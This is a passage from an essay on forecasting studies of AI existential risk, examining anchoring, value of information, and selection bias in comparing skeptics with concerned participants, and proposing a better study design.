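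Numbers that people have already seen may have a similar influence. The 2022 tournament gave forecasters a list of seven earlier estimates of AI risk, four of which were exactly 5%. The experts' median for extinction was fairly close to this, at 3%. Among members of the public, the median estimate of existential risk fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million when the organisers used a different format with different example probabilities. Forecasters who spend months on a question should give steadier estimates, but nobody has a track record of forecasting human extinction that could be used to correct them.

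None of this shows who is right. People who are worried about AI have a good reason to join a movement that works on it, so their worry could as easily be the cause of their social ties as the result. Many may also have joined because they found the arguments convincing.

### Do skeptics know what would change their minds?

The strongest evidence for separate reasons comes from the questions that individual skeptics found most informative. Rosenberg and colleagues scored each question by its value of information, or how much a participant should expect to learn about the risk from the answer. They expressed this as a share of what the participant would learn by finding out whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe.

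The best question for the skeptics as a group scored only 1.15% for the median skeptic. But the median score for each skeptic's own best question was 9.5%, compared with 5.3% for the concerned group. For a skeptic whose estimate is 1%, a question that scores 9.5% might have a 20% chance of a "yes" that raises the estimate to 3.4% and an 80% chance of a "no" that lowers it to 0.4%.

So different skeptics may have had different cruxes, as we would expect if their reasons were separate. However, the 9.5% is probably too high. Each person answered more than 30 questions, spending about ten minutes on most of them, and the highest score in a long list of rough guesses tends to be an overestimate.

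Few questions would change skeptics' estimates much, but this doesn't show that they are closed-minded. Any very low estimate, whatever the reason for it, implies that large increases are unlikely. A person whose estimate is 0.1% can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance of ending up at 1% or above, because that possibility alone would contribute more than 0.1% to the estimate.

The skeptics also differed greatly from each other. Their first estimates ranged from 0.0000001% to 3%, and their final ones from 0.0001% to 2%. At the end, the highest estimate was still 20,000 times the lowest, while the groups' medians differed by a factor of 167. The most worried skeptic, at 2%, was close to the least worried concerned participant, at 2.4%. The skeptics therefore probably did not all share one outlook to the same degree, but this does not show that they had different reasons, since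 people with the same outlook could put different numbers on it.

Nor is it clear that people can say in advance what will move them. Concerned participants often said that particular AI policies would hardly change their estimates. Yet of the six who lowered their estimates during the study, three gave the growing political response to AI as the reason. (General political attention is not quite the same as a particular policy, so this may not be a contradiction.)

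The concerned group also reversed its answer about lethal AI incidents. In quick forecasts, two incidents that killed large and increasing numbers of people by 2030 would have been among its greatest causes for alarm. After about an hour of thought, the median concerned participant expected such incidents to lower the estimate of existential catastrophe to 17%.

People may find it hard to imagine a future event and everything that would come with it, so this doesn't mean that they invent reasons for conclusions they have already reached. But a skeptic who says that better robots would make no difference may also be wrong, so answers to hypothetical questions are weak evidence for any of the four explanations.

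### Why the 2023 study exaggerates the pattern

Choosing people with extreme views makes beliefs look more closely connected than they are. Suppose that among everyone who has thought about AI risk, distrust of theory has a correlation of 0.3 with low estimates. Researchers then pick only people whose estimates are at least 1.5 standard deviations from the average, in either direction. If both variables follow a bell curve, the estimates in this sample have a standard deviation about u = 1.98 times as large as in the whole population. The correlation r in the population becomes

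ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²) ≈ 0.53

in the sample. Distrust of theory would account for 9% of the variation in people's estimates overall, but for 28% in the study.

The sample is also small. With 22 people, a measured correlation of 0.53 would be compatible with true values from about 0.14 to 0.78 among people chosen in the same way. Rosenberg and colleagues described the groups' worldviews in words and did not calculate correlations like this, but any comparison of two extreme groups is subject to the same exaggeration. Field's two clusters of beliefs are less likely to be exaggerated in this way, because respondents to that survey did not have to hold extreme views.

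The two groups also differed in other ways. Most of the skeptics were superforecasters, so anything superforecasters have in common will look like part of the skeptics' worldview. For instance, Rosenberg and colleagues suggested that the skeptics may be more conscientious, because they spent more time on the questions and were more likely to meet deadlines. But a competition for accurate forecasters probably selects for conscientiousness, so we can't infer from this difference that conscientiousness makes people less worried about AI.

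Even a reliable correlation would not show what causes what. Distrust of long arguments may lead someone to a low estimate, or someone who finds extinction implausible may decide that the argument for it must be flawed, and so come to distrust long arguments. Experience could also cause both, because a person who has spent years forecasting elections and wars has learned that most dramatic predictions fail, but has had no chance to learn how well that lesson applies to new technologies over 80 years.

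### How to tell the explanations apart

A better study would recruit people across the whole range of estimates, including superforecasters who are worried about AI and AI researchers who are not. It would need about 194 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2.

Before mentioning AI, the researchers would measure each person's general outlook. They could ask for forecasts of other disasters and of how quickly familiar technologies will spread. They could also show participants arguments with many steps on unrelated subjects, and ask how much they trusted them. Participants would then estimate the chance of AI catastrophe, with three things varying at random:

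- **The deadline.** Some would forecast to 2100, some to 2200 and some to 3000. Everyone would forecast the same outcome, so that a broader definition could not close the gap as it did in 2023.
- **The steps.** Some would estimate the total first and others the steps first. Some would list what must go wrong, and others what must go right.
- **The situation.** Some would assume that a hostile superhuman AI already exists and is trying to take control, much like Wesley's aliens.

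Each participant would then see strong, real evidence about one obstacle, such as a factory that robots can run without people. If the doubts are separate reasons, the evidence should mainly change estimates of the chance that AI wins, and only among people who had relied on slow robotics. If a general outlook matters most, the measurements taken before anyone mentioned AI should predict people's estimates for every step. If timing matters most, the groups' estimates should converge as the deadline moves later. If people settle on an estimate first and find reasons afterwards, those who accept the evidence should keep their overall estimates and give new reasons for them.

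The last result would be the hardest to interpret, because a person might keep the same total for other good reasons that had not come up before. The researchers could reduce this problem by asking participants at the start to list all their reasons and predict how they would respond if each one proved wrong. The 2023 study already recorded many predictions of this kind for events up to 2030, so a follow-up with the same 22 people could compare what they said would change their minds with what actually did.
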